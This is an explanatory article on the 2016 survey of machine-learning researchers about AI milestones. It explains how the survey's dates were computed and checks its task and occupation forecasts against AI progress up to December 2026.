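# The 2016 Expert Survey on AI Milestones and How Its Forecasts Held Up

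## How the survey was run and what its dates mean

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI online with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. The 352 machine-learning researchers who responded estimated when machines could do 32 specific tasks, four occupations and all human work. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported forecasts that AI would outperform humans at translation by 2024, school essays by 2026, truck driving by 2027, retail sales by 2031, bestselling books by 2049 and surgery by 2053. *Viewpoint* (2018), the peer-reviewed version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, gave the same dates.

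Each of the six dates in the list is the year in which the respondents' averaged forecast reaches 50%, so "by 2024" means that the group thought translation about as likely to come after 2024 as before it. Even if the group were perfectly calibrated, roughly half of such milestones would arrive after their listed dates.

The dates also refer to when something would be possible, whether or not anyone did it. Respondents were told to count each of the 32 tasks as feasible once a lab with top-level resources could get a machine to do it in under a year, even if no lab would want to. An occupation counted once unaided machines could do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. The instruction was "Think feasibility, not adoption," according to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. The truck-driving forecast could therefore come true even if people still drove every truck.

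This makes the forecasts harder to check, because if a lab could reach a milestone but never tries, it leaves no evidence. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) describe a 2019 follow-up survey in which they instead asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public", to make the outcomes easier to verify.

The short labels also leave out some detail. "Translating languages" meant doing as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation, which is easier than matching a professional translator. The "bestselling book" was a novel or short story good enough to make the *New York Times* list, so respondents did not have to guess whether readers would buy a machine's novel.

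### Who answered

The team tried to survey everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS or ICML conferences, two leading machine learning venues. They contacted 1,634 researchers and received 352 responses (21%) between May 3 and June 28, 2016. The invitation didn't mention the survey's subject or goals, because researchers with strong views about AI might be more likely than others to answer a survey about it. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and every tenth person who completed it received $250.

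Each person got a random subset of the questions, and those who reached the task questions saw four of the 32. Sample sizes therefore vary widely between questions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on a later repeat of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) count 259 responses in 2016 to the main question about machines doing every task, and 97 to the question about automating every occupation. Between 24 and 52 people gave dates for each single task, including 42 for translation and 27 for writing a bestselling novel.

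Grace and colleagues compared the public profiles of respondents with those of 399 randomly chosen authors who had not responded to the invitation. (Their table lists 406 respondents, more than the 352 in the main text.) The respondents were more junior, averaging 2,740.5 citations against 4,528 for the non-respondents, and 8.6 years in the field against 11.1. Neither difference appears to be due to chance. Women made up 5.4% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents.

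Grace and colleagues call these differences small, but 40% fewer citations seems like a large gap. It probably matters less than its size suggests, because in their regression neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected machines to do every task. Where respondents had studied as undergraduates did predict it, with aggregate forecasts of 30 years for those from Asia and 74 for those from North America. Similar shares of respondents (30.5%) and non-respondents (34.3%) had studied in Asia. The regression did not cover the 32 tasks, so it offers only indirect evidence that the differences had little effect on those forecasts.

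### Two ways of asking the same question

The team asked for every date in one of two ways, each used with half of the respondents. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely in each case. In the fixed-years framing, they saw three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated how likely the milestone was within each.

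The two framings are logically the same question, so someone who gives AI an even chance of writing a good school essay within seven years should give it more than a 50% chance within ten. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of seven years. But those asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of 25%, and their median reached 50% only at twenty years. The date for an even chance is therefore 2023 or 2036, depending on the wording, and the published 2026 is a blend of the two.

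The table shows the published dates for the six headline milestones beside the raw medians listed in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

| Milestone | Question set | Fixed probabilities: years to a 50% chance | Fixed years: chance within 10 years | Published 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Tasks | 7 | 50% | 2024 |
| School essay | Tasks | 7 | 25% | 2026 |
| Truck driver | Occupations | 10 | 50% | 2027 |
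| Retail salesperson | Occupations | 13.5 | 30% | 2031 |
| Bestselling book | Tasks | 30 | 1% | 2049 |
| Surgeon | Occupations | 30 | 5% | 2053 |

The two framings agree on truck driving at the ten-year mark, but they can differ widely on other tasks, especially where people were confident. Respondents who named the number of years until a 90% chance gave a median of exactly ten for six tasks: phone banking, StarCraft 2, beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of play, folding laundry, learning to sort large numbers, and answering factoid questions. Those who named a probability for ten years gave these tasks between 40% and 70%.

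The pattern is less consistent near the middle of the scale. Fifteen tasks had a median of ten years for a 50% chance, so the other half of the sample should have given each of them about 50% at ten years. They gave less than 50% for seven of the tasks, exactly 50% for five, and more for three, including 65% for transcribing speech. With roughly 12 to 26 people per framing on each task, a fair amount of this variation could be noise.

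The general tendency is real. In the 2016 regression, people given the fixed-probabilities framing predicted about 29% fewer years until machines could do every task, other things equal. In the 2023 survey, where 1,714 people answered that question, Grace and colleagues found 17 years under one framing and 34 under the other. Nobody knows which framing gives more accurate answers. The 2016 team found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature and averaged over the two.

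### From three answers to one year

Whichever framing a person got, their answers gave three years, each paired with a probability. The team combined everyone's answers into a single date for the group as follows.

Take one respondent and plot the three pairs as points, with years from 2016 along the bottom and probability up the side. Fit a gamma curve to them. This is a standard curve that starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, with one parameter for its shape and another that stretches it along the time axis. If *F*(*t*) is the height of the curve after *t* years, the best fit is the one that makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible:

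(*F*(*t*₁) − *p*₁)² + (*F*(*t*₂) − *p*₂)² + (*F*(*t*₃) − *p*₃)²

Each respondent's forecast gives a probability for every future year. Taking the plain average of all respondents' probabilities for each year gives a new curve, and the aggregate date is the year in which that curve crosses 50%. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, pointed out that "median" in the paper's timeline and list of tasks means this date, which can differ from the middle respondent's answer.

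For the bestselling novel, for example, people given fixed probabilities had median answers of 10 years for a 10% chance, 30 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%, which puts the even-odds date at 2046. People given fixed years had median answers of 1% within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 62.5% within 50. A straight line between the last two points crosses 50% at 40 years, or 2056, but this is only a rough guide because the actual method uses each person's own curve. Averaging all 27 people's curves gave 33 years, which is the published date of 2049.

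One group gave the novel a 10% chance by 2026 and the other gave it 1%, a tenfold difference in the forecasts whose date has now arrived. The groups' even-odds dates differ by about a decade, which seems tolerable for a forecast this long.

The method also explains why the surgeon's published date is four years later than the novel's, even though both have a fixed-probabilities median of 30 years. The average uses the whole of every curve, and the fixed-years group gave surgery a 50% chance within 50 years, compared with 62.5% for the novel.

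Two choices in this procedure affect how much a date can be trusted. The first is the gamma curve, which always ends up at 100% and so can't represent the view of a respondent who thinks a milestone may never happen. The second is averaging the curves. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 answers using the median of the respondents' curve parameters instead, which they preferred partly because outliers affect it less. The date for machines doing every task hardly changed, moving from 2061 to 2058, but the date for the novel, based on 27 people's answers, moved from 2049 to 2059.

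The bars on the paper's timeline run from the year in which the averaged forecast reaches 25% to the year in which it reaches 75%. They show how unsure the respondents were about the future, but not how much the date would move with a different 27 people.

### Three sets of questions on one timeline

The timeline combines answers to three sets of questions, although it looks like a single ranking of milestones from easy to hard. The essay, the novel and translation come from the 32 tasks. Truck driving, retail and surgery come from a block in which respondents dated the automation of four occupations, the fourth being AI researcher. In the same block, they then named a job they expected to be among the last automated, and finally dated the full automation of labor, when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

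The third set of questions covered only high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The aggregate forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45.

Cost is part of the test for an occupation and for HLMI, but a task can count as feasible however expensive the machine is. Respondents were also asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption when dating HLMI, but not when dating the automation of occupations. The choice of question set can change a date much more than the choice of framing does. Full automation of labor was forecast to take 122 years, 77 years longer than HLMI, although the two sound like nearly the same event.

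Grace gave an example of the misreading she feared. On the timeline, "math research" comes well before "AI researcher", so a reader could conclude that AI research is harder to automate. But "math research" is a task and "AI researcher" is a whole job. A job called "math researcher" would also have come later than the task. The same caution applies to the headline list, where writing an essay (2026) and working as a truck driver (2027) appear close together. Comparing two tasks or two jobs is safer.

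### Why the authors expected some foresight

Grace and colleagues questioned whether AI experts can foresee AI progress at all. They cited Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and granted that AI may seem even harder to predict than politics because it depends on scientific breakthroughs.

Grace and colleagues had reasons for optimism about expert forecasts. Single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but computer hardware, genomics and solar energy have improved at impressively steady rates over longer periods. They saw similar trends in areas of AI such as game playing, computer vision and programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, and suggested that experts could use these trends to make predictions. They added that the average of many people's predictions is often much better than one randomly chosen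 person's.

Researchers could have based their forecasts on trends, but they may not have done so in a 12-minute survey, and a third of them said they had previously given little or very little thought to when something like HLMI would arrive. Averaging their answers cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that most of the field shares. The framing effect also suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast to report. By 2024, Grace and colleagues were themselves citing that effect as evidence against the accuracy of such forecasts.

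The 2017 paper noted that many of the milestones had dates within the coming decade, so the forecasts could be tested against events. For 20 of the 32 tasks, the aggregate date fell within ten years of the survey, or by mid-2026.

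## Twenty-nine tasks checked against outcomes

All twenty of those dates have now passed. Nine other tasks had dates ranging from 10.2 years after the survey, for explaining moves in a computer game, to 17.6 years, for beating the best Go players after playing no more practice games than a human champion plays. The last three tasks (the Putnam mathematics competition, publishable theorems and the bestselling novel) had dates more than 30 years after the survey.

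A task counted as feasible if a lab could build a machine to do it within a year, so any task a machine had done by December 2026 was already feasible at the ten-year mark in June.

In February 2023, Levermore (2023) judged that AI had publicly achieved ten of the 32 tasks. He called his judgments somewhat subjective and gave a 90% range of 7 to 15. AI can still do what it could do then, so his positive grades carry over to 2026. His negative grades are less useful now because he published them two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, and language models have improved greatly since.

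The table applies the full written condition for each task. "Likely met" marks an unsettled task that AI systems seem able to do, although part of the condition remains in doubt. "Unsettled" alone means the evidence is inconclusive, and for most of these tasks the last clear verdict is Levermore's.

| Task | Aggregate date (years after survey) | Levermore, Feb. 2023 | Status, Dec. 2026 | Deciding evidence or condition |
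|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 2019 (3.0) | Not met | Unsettled | Best humans still ahead in 2023 |
| World Series of Poker | 2020 (3.6) | Met | Met | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 |
| Folding laundry | 2022 (5.6) | Not met | Unsettled | Robots can fold; shop speed in doubt |
| StarCraft 2 | 2022 (6.0) | Not met | Unsettled | AlphaStar fell short of the best players |
| Sorting long lists | 2022 (6.2) | Met | Likely met | Models may know the solution already |
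| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2023 (6.6) | Not met | Unsettled | EfficientZero took two hours |
| Factoid questions | 2023 (7.2) | Met | Likely met | Must beat an expert who has internet access |
| Grouping unseen objects | 2023 (7.4) | Met | Met | Levermore's grade |
| Transcribing speech | 2024 (7.8) | Met | Met | Need only match a typical human |
| Translation | 2024 (8.0) | Not met | Likely met | Need only match a fluent amateur |
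| Phone banking | 2024 (8.2) | Not met | Unsettled | Must not annoy customers more than staff do |
| Simple Python | 2024 (8.2) | Met | Met | Models write quicksort on request |
| Any LEGO set | 2024 (8.4) | Not met | Unsettled | "Any" set, with general-purpose hardware |
| All Atari games | 2025 (8.8) | Not met | Likely met | Agent57 passed the benchmark on 57 games |
| Reading aloud | 2025 (9.0) | Not met | Likely met | Must fool an expert listener |
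| Recognizing an object from one image | 2025 (9.4) | Not met | Unsettled | Object must be new to the system |
| School essay | 2026 (9.6) | Not met | Likely met | High exam marks; detectors in doubt |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 (9.8) | Met | Likely met | Same test as factoids |
| Translating speech learned from subtitles | 2026 (10.0) | Not met | Unsettled | Films are the only source for the language |
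| Questions without definite answers | 2026 (10.0) | Met | Met | Answers need only be "good" |
| Explaining game moves | 2026 (10.2) | Met | Met | Need only satisfy a layman |
| Song in a given artist's style | 2027 (10.8) | Not met | Unsettled | Must fool experienced listeners |
| Top 40 song | 2027 (11.4) | Not met | Unsettled | "Rubberz" peaked at no. 58 |
| Video from a new angle | 2028 (11.6) | Met | Met | Levermore's grade |
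| 5 km race | 2028 (11.8) | Not met | Met | Robot averaged 11:57 per 5 km |
| New computer game in 10 minutes | 2028 (12.4) | Not met | Unsettled | Includes difficult games |
| Physical laws of a virtual world | 2031 (14.8) | Not met | Unsettled | System must run its own experiments |
| Translation with a "Rosetta stone" | 2033 (16.6) | Not met | Unsettled | One parallel document only |
| Go with human-scale training | 2034 (17.6) | Not met | Unsettled | AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games |

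### Language and code

The translation task sets a low standard, because the system only has to match a bilingual person with no training in translation. It must do this for most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Levermore thought AI fell short in early 2023. Today's language models probably meet the standard easily, and any remaining weakness in literary prose or small languages wouldn't count against them. A broad comparison with untrained bilinguals would settle the question, but translation researchers usually compare machines with professionals.

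Two harder tasks involve a language that is new to the system. In one, the system learns to translate speech by watching subtitled films. In the other, it translates text using a single document written in both the new language and a known one. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model could translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Those materials included a whole grammar book and a word list, which give far more help than a single bilingual document.

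AI can write essays well enough, but whether they pass a plagiarism detector depends on what the detector checks for. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. In 2016, plagiarism detectors looked for passages copied from existing texts, and a newly generated essay would normally pass. Turnitin, a widely used detector, added a check for AI writing in 2023. An essay might fail that check without containing any plagiarism, so the 2016 meaning seems fairer.

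Speech transcription is easier to grade than reading aloud. A transcription system must match a typical person when speakers have varied accents and the room is noisy. Levermore judged that AI had reached this level by 2023, nearly a year before the aggregate date. The reading task requires a recording that an expert listener can't tell from a voice actor's. Synthetic voices now fool many ordinary listeners, but an expert who hears a long passage has more chances to notice something odd.

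The phone banking task also has two parts, since the system must handle calls as well as human operators do, including one-off requests such as replacing a card, and must not annoy customers more than the operators would. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the cuts in August and apologized. This shows that one bank overestimated one product, but a leading lab might still have been able to build a better one within a year. Staffing decisions also don't measure how annoyed the callers were.

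The question-answering tasks have different standards. For factoids ("How many species of lizard can be found in Great Britain?") and open-ended factual questions, the machine has to do better than an expert who can search the internet. A quick search can answer these questions, which leaves little room for improvement. Levermore counted both tasks as met, which is reasonable if speed counts as part of doing better. For questions with no definite answer, such as whether seeing a chiropractor is safe, the machine only has to give a good answer.

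Simple Python seems to be the most obvious success, since language models routinely write quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, on request. But under the written condition, the system is "given only" a specification of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work. "Given" could refer to the request or to everything the model has seen. Under the second reading, current language models don't qualify, because their training data contain many copies of quicksort. The first reading is more natural, because the survey team usually mentioned training when they wanted to set rules for it. In the task on new computer games, for example, they specified that the system could train on other games.

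The same objection applies more strongly to the task of learning to sort long lists. The system has to learn this without being given the form of the solution. According to a note in the question, an earlier program had managed it only by training on step-by-step records of the computation. A model that has read textbook sorting algorithms has had at least as much help. Levermore counted this task as met too, but under a strict reading it may not have been.

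### Games

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's poker program Pluribus beat professional players at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019, about half a year before the aggregate date. It started every hand with a fresh stack of chips, whereas players in the World Series of Poker carry their losses into the next hand and face rising stakes. This difference probably doesn't matter much, because the task requires playing "well enough to win", and amateurs have won the main event.

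DeepMind's AlphaStar did not meet the survey's condition for StarCraft 2, part of which is missing from the paper. The description in Grace and colleagues' table of tasks breaks off after "at least 50", but the full question on the AI Impacts page is about beating the best human players at least 50% of the time "given a video of the screen". In 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, which still left it below the very best. It also received lists of units and their properties directly from the game instead of working them out from video. A lab might have closed both gaps with another year's work.

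The Atari results are closer. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 outscored the standard human benchmark, set by a professional game tester, on all 57 games in the usual test set. Levermore still marked "all Atari games" as not met, and hundreds of Atari games do fall outside that set. However, the survey's other Atari question includes the statement that an earlier system beat professional testers on "47% of games", a figure from a benchmark set. If "games" means the same thing in both questions, Agent57 succeeded about five years early.

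That other question is about outperforming novices on half the games after 20 minutes of play. EfficientZero, a 2021 system from researchers at Tsinghua University and Berkeley, beat the human benchmark on a typical game after two hours. A novice is a weaker opponent than a professional tester, so EfficientZero may have been closer to the milestone than the sixfold difference in playing time suggests.

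Angry Birds is the most surprising case. Respondents rated it the easiest of all the tasks, with a 90% chance of success within six or ten years, depending on the framing (Grace 2017). Researchers hold an annual contest in which programs face human players on new levels, but Levermore found in 2023 that machines still hadn't beaten the best humans. The task may have been harder than it looked, because a program has to predict how a pile of blocks will collapse. It's also possible that no leading lab made a serious attempt. The contest results alone can't rule out this second explanation, which would mean that Angry Birds was feasible all along under the survey's definition.

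A similar problem affects the Go task. The survey team estimated that AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in the life of the champion Lee Sedol. In 2017, after 4.9 million games of self-play, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version that had beaten Lee. The number of games had fallen about twentyfold in little more than a year, but it was still about a hundred times Lee's total. Once programs could beat every human player, labs had less reason to reduce it further.

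The condition for explaining a machine's moves is oddly easy to meet, because the explanation only has to feel "concise and complete to a layman". A fluent account can satisfy a layman even if it has little to do with how the machine chose the move. The task is therefore met, although it does not require finding the machine's actual reasons, which is a harder problem.

The last game-like task requires a system to explore a virtual world and write down the differential equations that govern it. Programs have recovered equations of motion from recorded data since 2009, but that doesn't show that a system can decide which experiments to run, as this task also requires.

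### Physical tasks

The clearest change since Levermore's review is in running. Fortune (2026) carried an Associated Press report that a humanoid robot built by Honor, a Chinese smartphone maker, won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing on April 19, 2026. The robot finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, beating the human world record of 57:20, and found its own way around the course, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record by seven* (2026). Another robot, which was remotely controlled, finished in 48:19.

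The survey question was about a 5 km race through city streets against the fastest runners. Honor's autonomous robot averaged 11 minutes and 57 seconds per 5 km over a distance four times as long, and no person has run 5 km in under 12 minutes. This is enough to conclude that the task is feasible without staging the shorter race.

This success came almost two years before the aggregate date. At the first race, in 2025, only 6 of 21 robots finished, and many fell over (Smithsonian Magazine, 2026). But the survey counts a task as feasible if a lab could do it within a year, so beating the fastest humans was already feasible at about the time of that race, even though the robots' performance gave good reason to doubt it.

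Robots have had more trouble with manual tasks. In 2024, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking clothes out of a dryer and folding them, but the survey condition is to fold "as well and as fast as" the median clothing store employee. A video of careful folding addresses only the quality requirement, and employees who fold the same few garments all day are fast. The LEGO task is difficult because the robot must be able to follow the instructions for "any" set, including those with thousands of small pieces, and a machine designed specially for LEGO doesn't count.

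### Recognizing objects and building scenes

Grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects and recognizing an object from one example are closely related tasks, but Levermore counted only the first as met. The second involves finding the object in real scenes as reliably as a typical person can. It has also become harder to test, because the survey's example is a platypus and a large modern model has almost certainly seen many pictures of platypuses. A fair test needs an object that doesn't appear in the training data.

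Levermore also credited AI with turning a short video into a 3D scene and filming it from a substantially different angle. His short label for the task mentions a photograph, but the survey question allows a video, which contains more information about the scene. The aggregate date for this task was 2028, so AI achieved it about five years early.

### Music

The system has to output a whole song, as an audio file, that is "good enough to reach the US Top 40". The nearest case is "Rubberz", released by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, which reached no. 58 on the *Billboard* Hot 100, according to Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026). If it was the first AI-generated song on that chart, no such song had reached the Top 40 by early August 2026.

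How much of the song AI produced is also disputed. Fenix Flexin allegedly used Treblo's music generator. Treblo's detection tool rated the song "very likely Treblo", and the company puts the tool's false positive rate below 1 in 10,000. Catlin (2026), in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With*, reports that the rapper eventually admitted using AI but insisted it had played no part in the recording. The producer Medasin thinks the rapper added his own vocals over a finished Treblo track. If so, the software output a complete song, though the public heard a version with a human voice on it.

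Chart positions are imperfect evidence. An established rapper can bring attention to a song that would otherwise go unnoticed. Conversely, DJRobBlog, a personal music blog, reports that *Billboard* kept one suspected AI song off the Hot 100 although it had earned enough points. Another AI song, "Walk My Walk", reached first place on a *Billboard* chart, but Heise's *Walk My Walk* explains that the chart ranked country songs by digital sales, a much narrower measure than the Hot 100. The forecast date for a Top 40 song is 2027, so that milestone isn't late yet.

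### How many of the twenty came true

Under a strict reading, which requires every part of a task's condition to hold, AI has met five of the twenty due tasks: playing poker, grouping unseen objects, transcribing speech, writing simple Python and answering questions without definite answers. A lenient reading brings the total to twelve by adding the seven "likely met" tasks: sorting, answering the two kinds of factual question, translating, playing all Atari games, reading aloud and writing the school essay.

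Both counts are minimums, because AI may have met some of the other eight tasks since 2023, and labs may be able to do others they have never tried. AI has also met three of the nine tasks with later dates: explaining game moves, video from a new angle and the 5 km race.

Tasks involving language and code tended to come early. AI could give good answers to questions without definite answers at least three years before the aggregate date, and it could write simple Python more than a year before. Levermore noticed in 2023 that text and coding were ahead of the forecasts while games and robotics were behind. The half-marathon is an exception for robotics, because running came early, but folding laundry, forecast for 2022, may still be too slow.

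The forecasts for games also had mixed results. AI met the poker milestone roughly on time and probably met the one for the full set of Atari games early. Respondents had expected the Angry Birds milestone first of all, but it was still unmet more than three years after its forecast date.

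## Mathematics, bestselling novels and whole occupations

The three tasks that respondents placed furthest away were writing a bestselling novel (2049), matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition (2050) and proving theorems for top mathematics journals (2059). The Putnam is a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates in North America. AI reached the Putnam milestone in 2025 and has probably reached the one for theorems too, but it is harder to tell whether it could write a bestselling novel.

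### Mathematics

In November 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student scored 90. Solutions to that exam had been public for months, so the model could have seen some of them in training. The start-up Axiom ran a cleaner test in December 2025 by giving its system the new exam. The system solved eight of the twelve problems in the time students had and the other four later, all with proofs that a computer could check. The survey question set no time limit, so this result met the milestone, about 24 years earlier than the aggregate forecast.

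The theorem task is more demanding because it requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, and to come up with the theorems itself.

AI's most famous proof clearly meets the quality standard but not the autonomy standard. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

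Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). He steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The work was a collaboration, and it started from a conjecture that mathematicians had already spent 167 years on.

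A less famous release is better evidence for "routinely and autonomously." Torres (2026), summarizing reporting by *Quanta Magazine* in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, writes that OpenAI published 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them produced from a single prompt. Many may be too minor for a top journal, but if even one in ten is good enough, that is more than most mathematicians publish in such journals in a career.

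This is a large change from the year before. In 2025, mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It made small improvements on the best known solutions to 23 of them and matched the best known solutions to 36. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said that an expert might have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work.

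OpenAI's internal model has also settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it carried a $1 million Millennium Prize. It is a poor test of autonomy, though, because rumors about the proof's origins were circulating among mathematicians before the announcement. OpenAI denies all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

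AI can work on mathematics for long stretches without mathematical help. In August 2026, Claude spent eleven days translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but Anthropic states that they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, so the project does not show that Claude can discover new mathematics.

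The remaining doubt is about "generating the theorems to prove", since a person usually names the problem in the prompt. The closest thing to an exception happened by accident in August, when an Anthropic employee without advanced mathematical training asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains that Claude failed but proved something nobody had asked for, that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function behave as the hypothesis predicts, up from 41.6%. The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that this came after 650 failed ideas and a three-word nudge, with about 60 copies of the model working for a day and a half. But mathematicians had been raising that percentage for decades, so it took little mathematical taste to see that a higher one would interest them.

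The theorem task has probably been met, about 33 years earlier than forecast. The survey's definition of feasible gives a lab a year to build the system, and models that can prove hundreds of new results can presumably also be set to propose their own. The survey asked whether the theorems are publishable, so it shouldn't matter that no journal would print the Riemann proof's 17 million lines of code, or that Alpöge's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

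People who followed the field much more closely than the 12-minute survey required were also surprised. The Korea Daily reports that on October 15, 2026, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof 36 days later.

### The bestselling novel

Respondents to the 2023 survey still expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. Among those given the fixed-probabilities framing, the expected wait for the novel had fallen by about six years since the 2022 survey, while the wait for theorems had hardly changed, according to Grace and colleagues. ChatGPT, released between the two surveys, wrote fluent prose but was bad at mathematics, so this was a natural change. However, AI has since progressed faster in mathematics than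 in novel writing.

No novel openly credited to AI appears to have made the *New York Times* bestseller list by December 2026. This is only limited evidence that AI has missed the milestone, which requires just a story "good enough" for the list. Many books get there partly because readers already know the author. Publishers and readers may also avoid a book they know a machine wrote, and an author who used AI for most of a book has good reasons to keep quiet about it.

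Direct comparisons of quality are more useful, but they use short texts. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) compared trained writers' and AI models' imitations of well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions to those from an ordinary chatbot with a careful prompt, but they preferred the AI's version after the researchers had trained a model on an author's complete works. A novel is perhaps 200 times as long as these passages and has to stay coherent throughout. Whether AI can write a bestselling novel is still unsettled, and the forecast date of 2049 is many years away.

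### Truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons

The aggregate dates for all four occupations are still in the future. Occupations are harder to check than tasks because a machine has to do the whole job, and its cost matters. Respondents were also told to ignore any part of a job where being human is itself an advantage, so a customer's wish to deal with a person doesn't count against the machine.

Truck driving has the nearest forecast date, 2027. Aurora Innovation began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025. A few weeks later it put an observer, who does not drive, back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer had asked for one. By early 2026 Aurora reported about 250,000 driverless miles and had added a route of roughly 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix. Federal rules require a lone human driver to take a long rest on a trip of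 that length, so driverless trucks have an advantage in cost and speed.

So long-distance highway driving in good conditions looks feasible. A truck driver also backs up to crowded loading docks, secures loads, fits snow chains and deals with breakdowns, and Aurora's service between depots doesn't test most of these tasks. It is also unclear whether the service costs less than a driver once its support staff are included. The small number of driverless trucks on American roads reflects adoption and doesn't show whether automating the whole job is feasible.

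For retail salespeople (2031), conversation is probably the easy part by now. The job also involves physical work, such as folding clothes at shop speed, which robots haven't clearly managed, and it requires judgment. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, where staff talked it into discounts and it lost money. Models have improved so much since then that this result is probably out of date, but no robot is known to restock shelves, fold sweaters and find the right size for less than a shop assistant's wage.

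The forecast date for surgery, 2053, is much further off. In July 2025, a team led by Ji Woong Kim and Axel Krieger at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out one phase of gallbladder removal without human help. It successfully clipped and cut the duct and artery on all eight pig gallbladders, though it was slower than a surgeon. The robot had learned from videos of surgeons and could correct its own mistakes. But the organs had been removed from the animals, so they could not bleed as a living patient's would. A surgeon also decides whether to operate and what to do when the anatomy is unusual.

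### AI researchers

Respondents thought their own job would outlast the other three by decades, but exactly how many is unclear. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander put the date 80 years away, or about 2096 (Alexander 2017, in *SSC Journal Club*), but his figure for the novel differs from the paper's by seven years, so this one may be off too. Grace and colleagues break the forecasts down by where respondents had studied, giving 80 years for Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America. The date for the whole group is therefore probably around 2100 or later.

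The raw medians from AI Impacts show how little that date rests on. The table includes the other long-range questions for comparison.

| Milestone | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | 0%, 1%, 10% | 25, 50, 100 |
| Job the respondent expected to be among the last | 0%, 0%, 3.5% | 50, 100, 200 |
| Full automation of labor | 0%, 0.01%, 3% | 50, 90, 200 |
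| HLMI | 1%, 10%, 30% (at 40 years, because of a typo) | 15, 40, 100 |

Half of the respondents gave a 50% chance within 50 years, while the other half gave only 10%. The second group's question stopped at 50 years, so their date for a 50% chance had to come from the gamma curve. A curve with a shape of 3 and a scale of 45 years fits their medians closely, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 120 years. Much of the gap between 2066 and 2100 therefore comes from extending a curve far beyond the period these respondents were asked about.

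The forecast also looks odd because it is decades later than the one for theorems, but as Grace warned, proving theorems is a task and AI research is a job. The Riemann proof illustrates the difference. Claude supplied much of the mathematics, but Alpöge chose the problem, decided which approaches deserved more time and judged when the work was finished. An AI researcher has to do all of this, as well as run expensive experiments and persuade colleagues to pay for them. The cost condition also applies only to the job.

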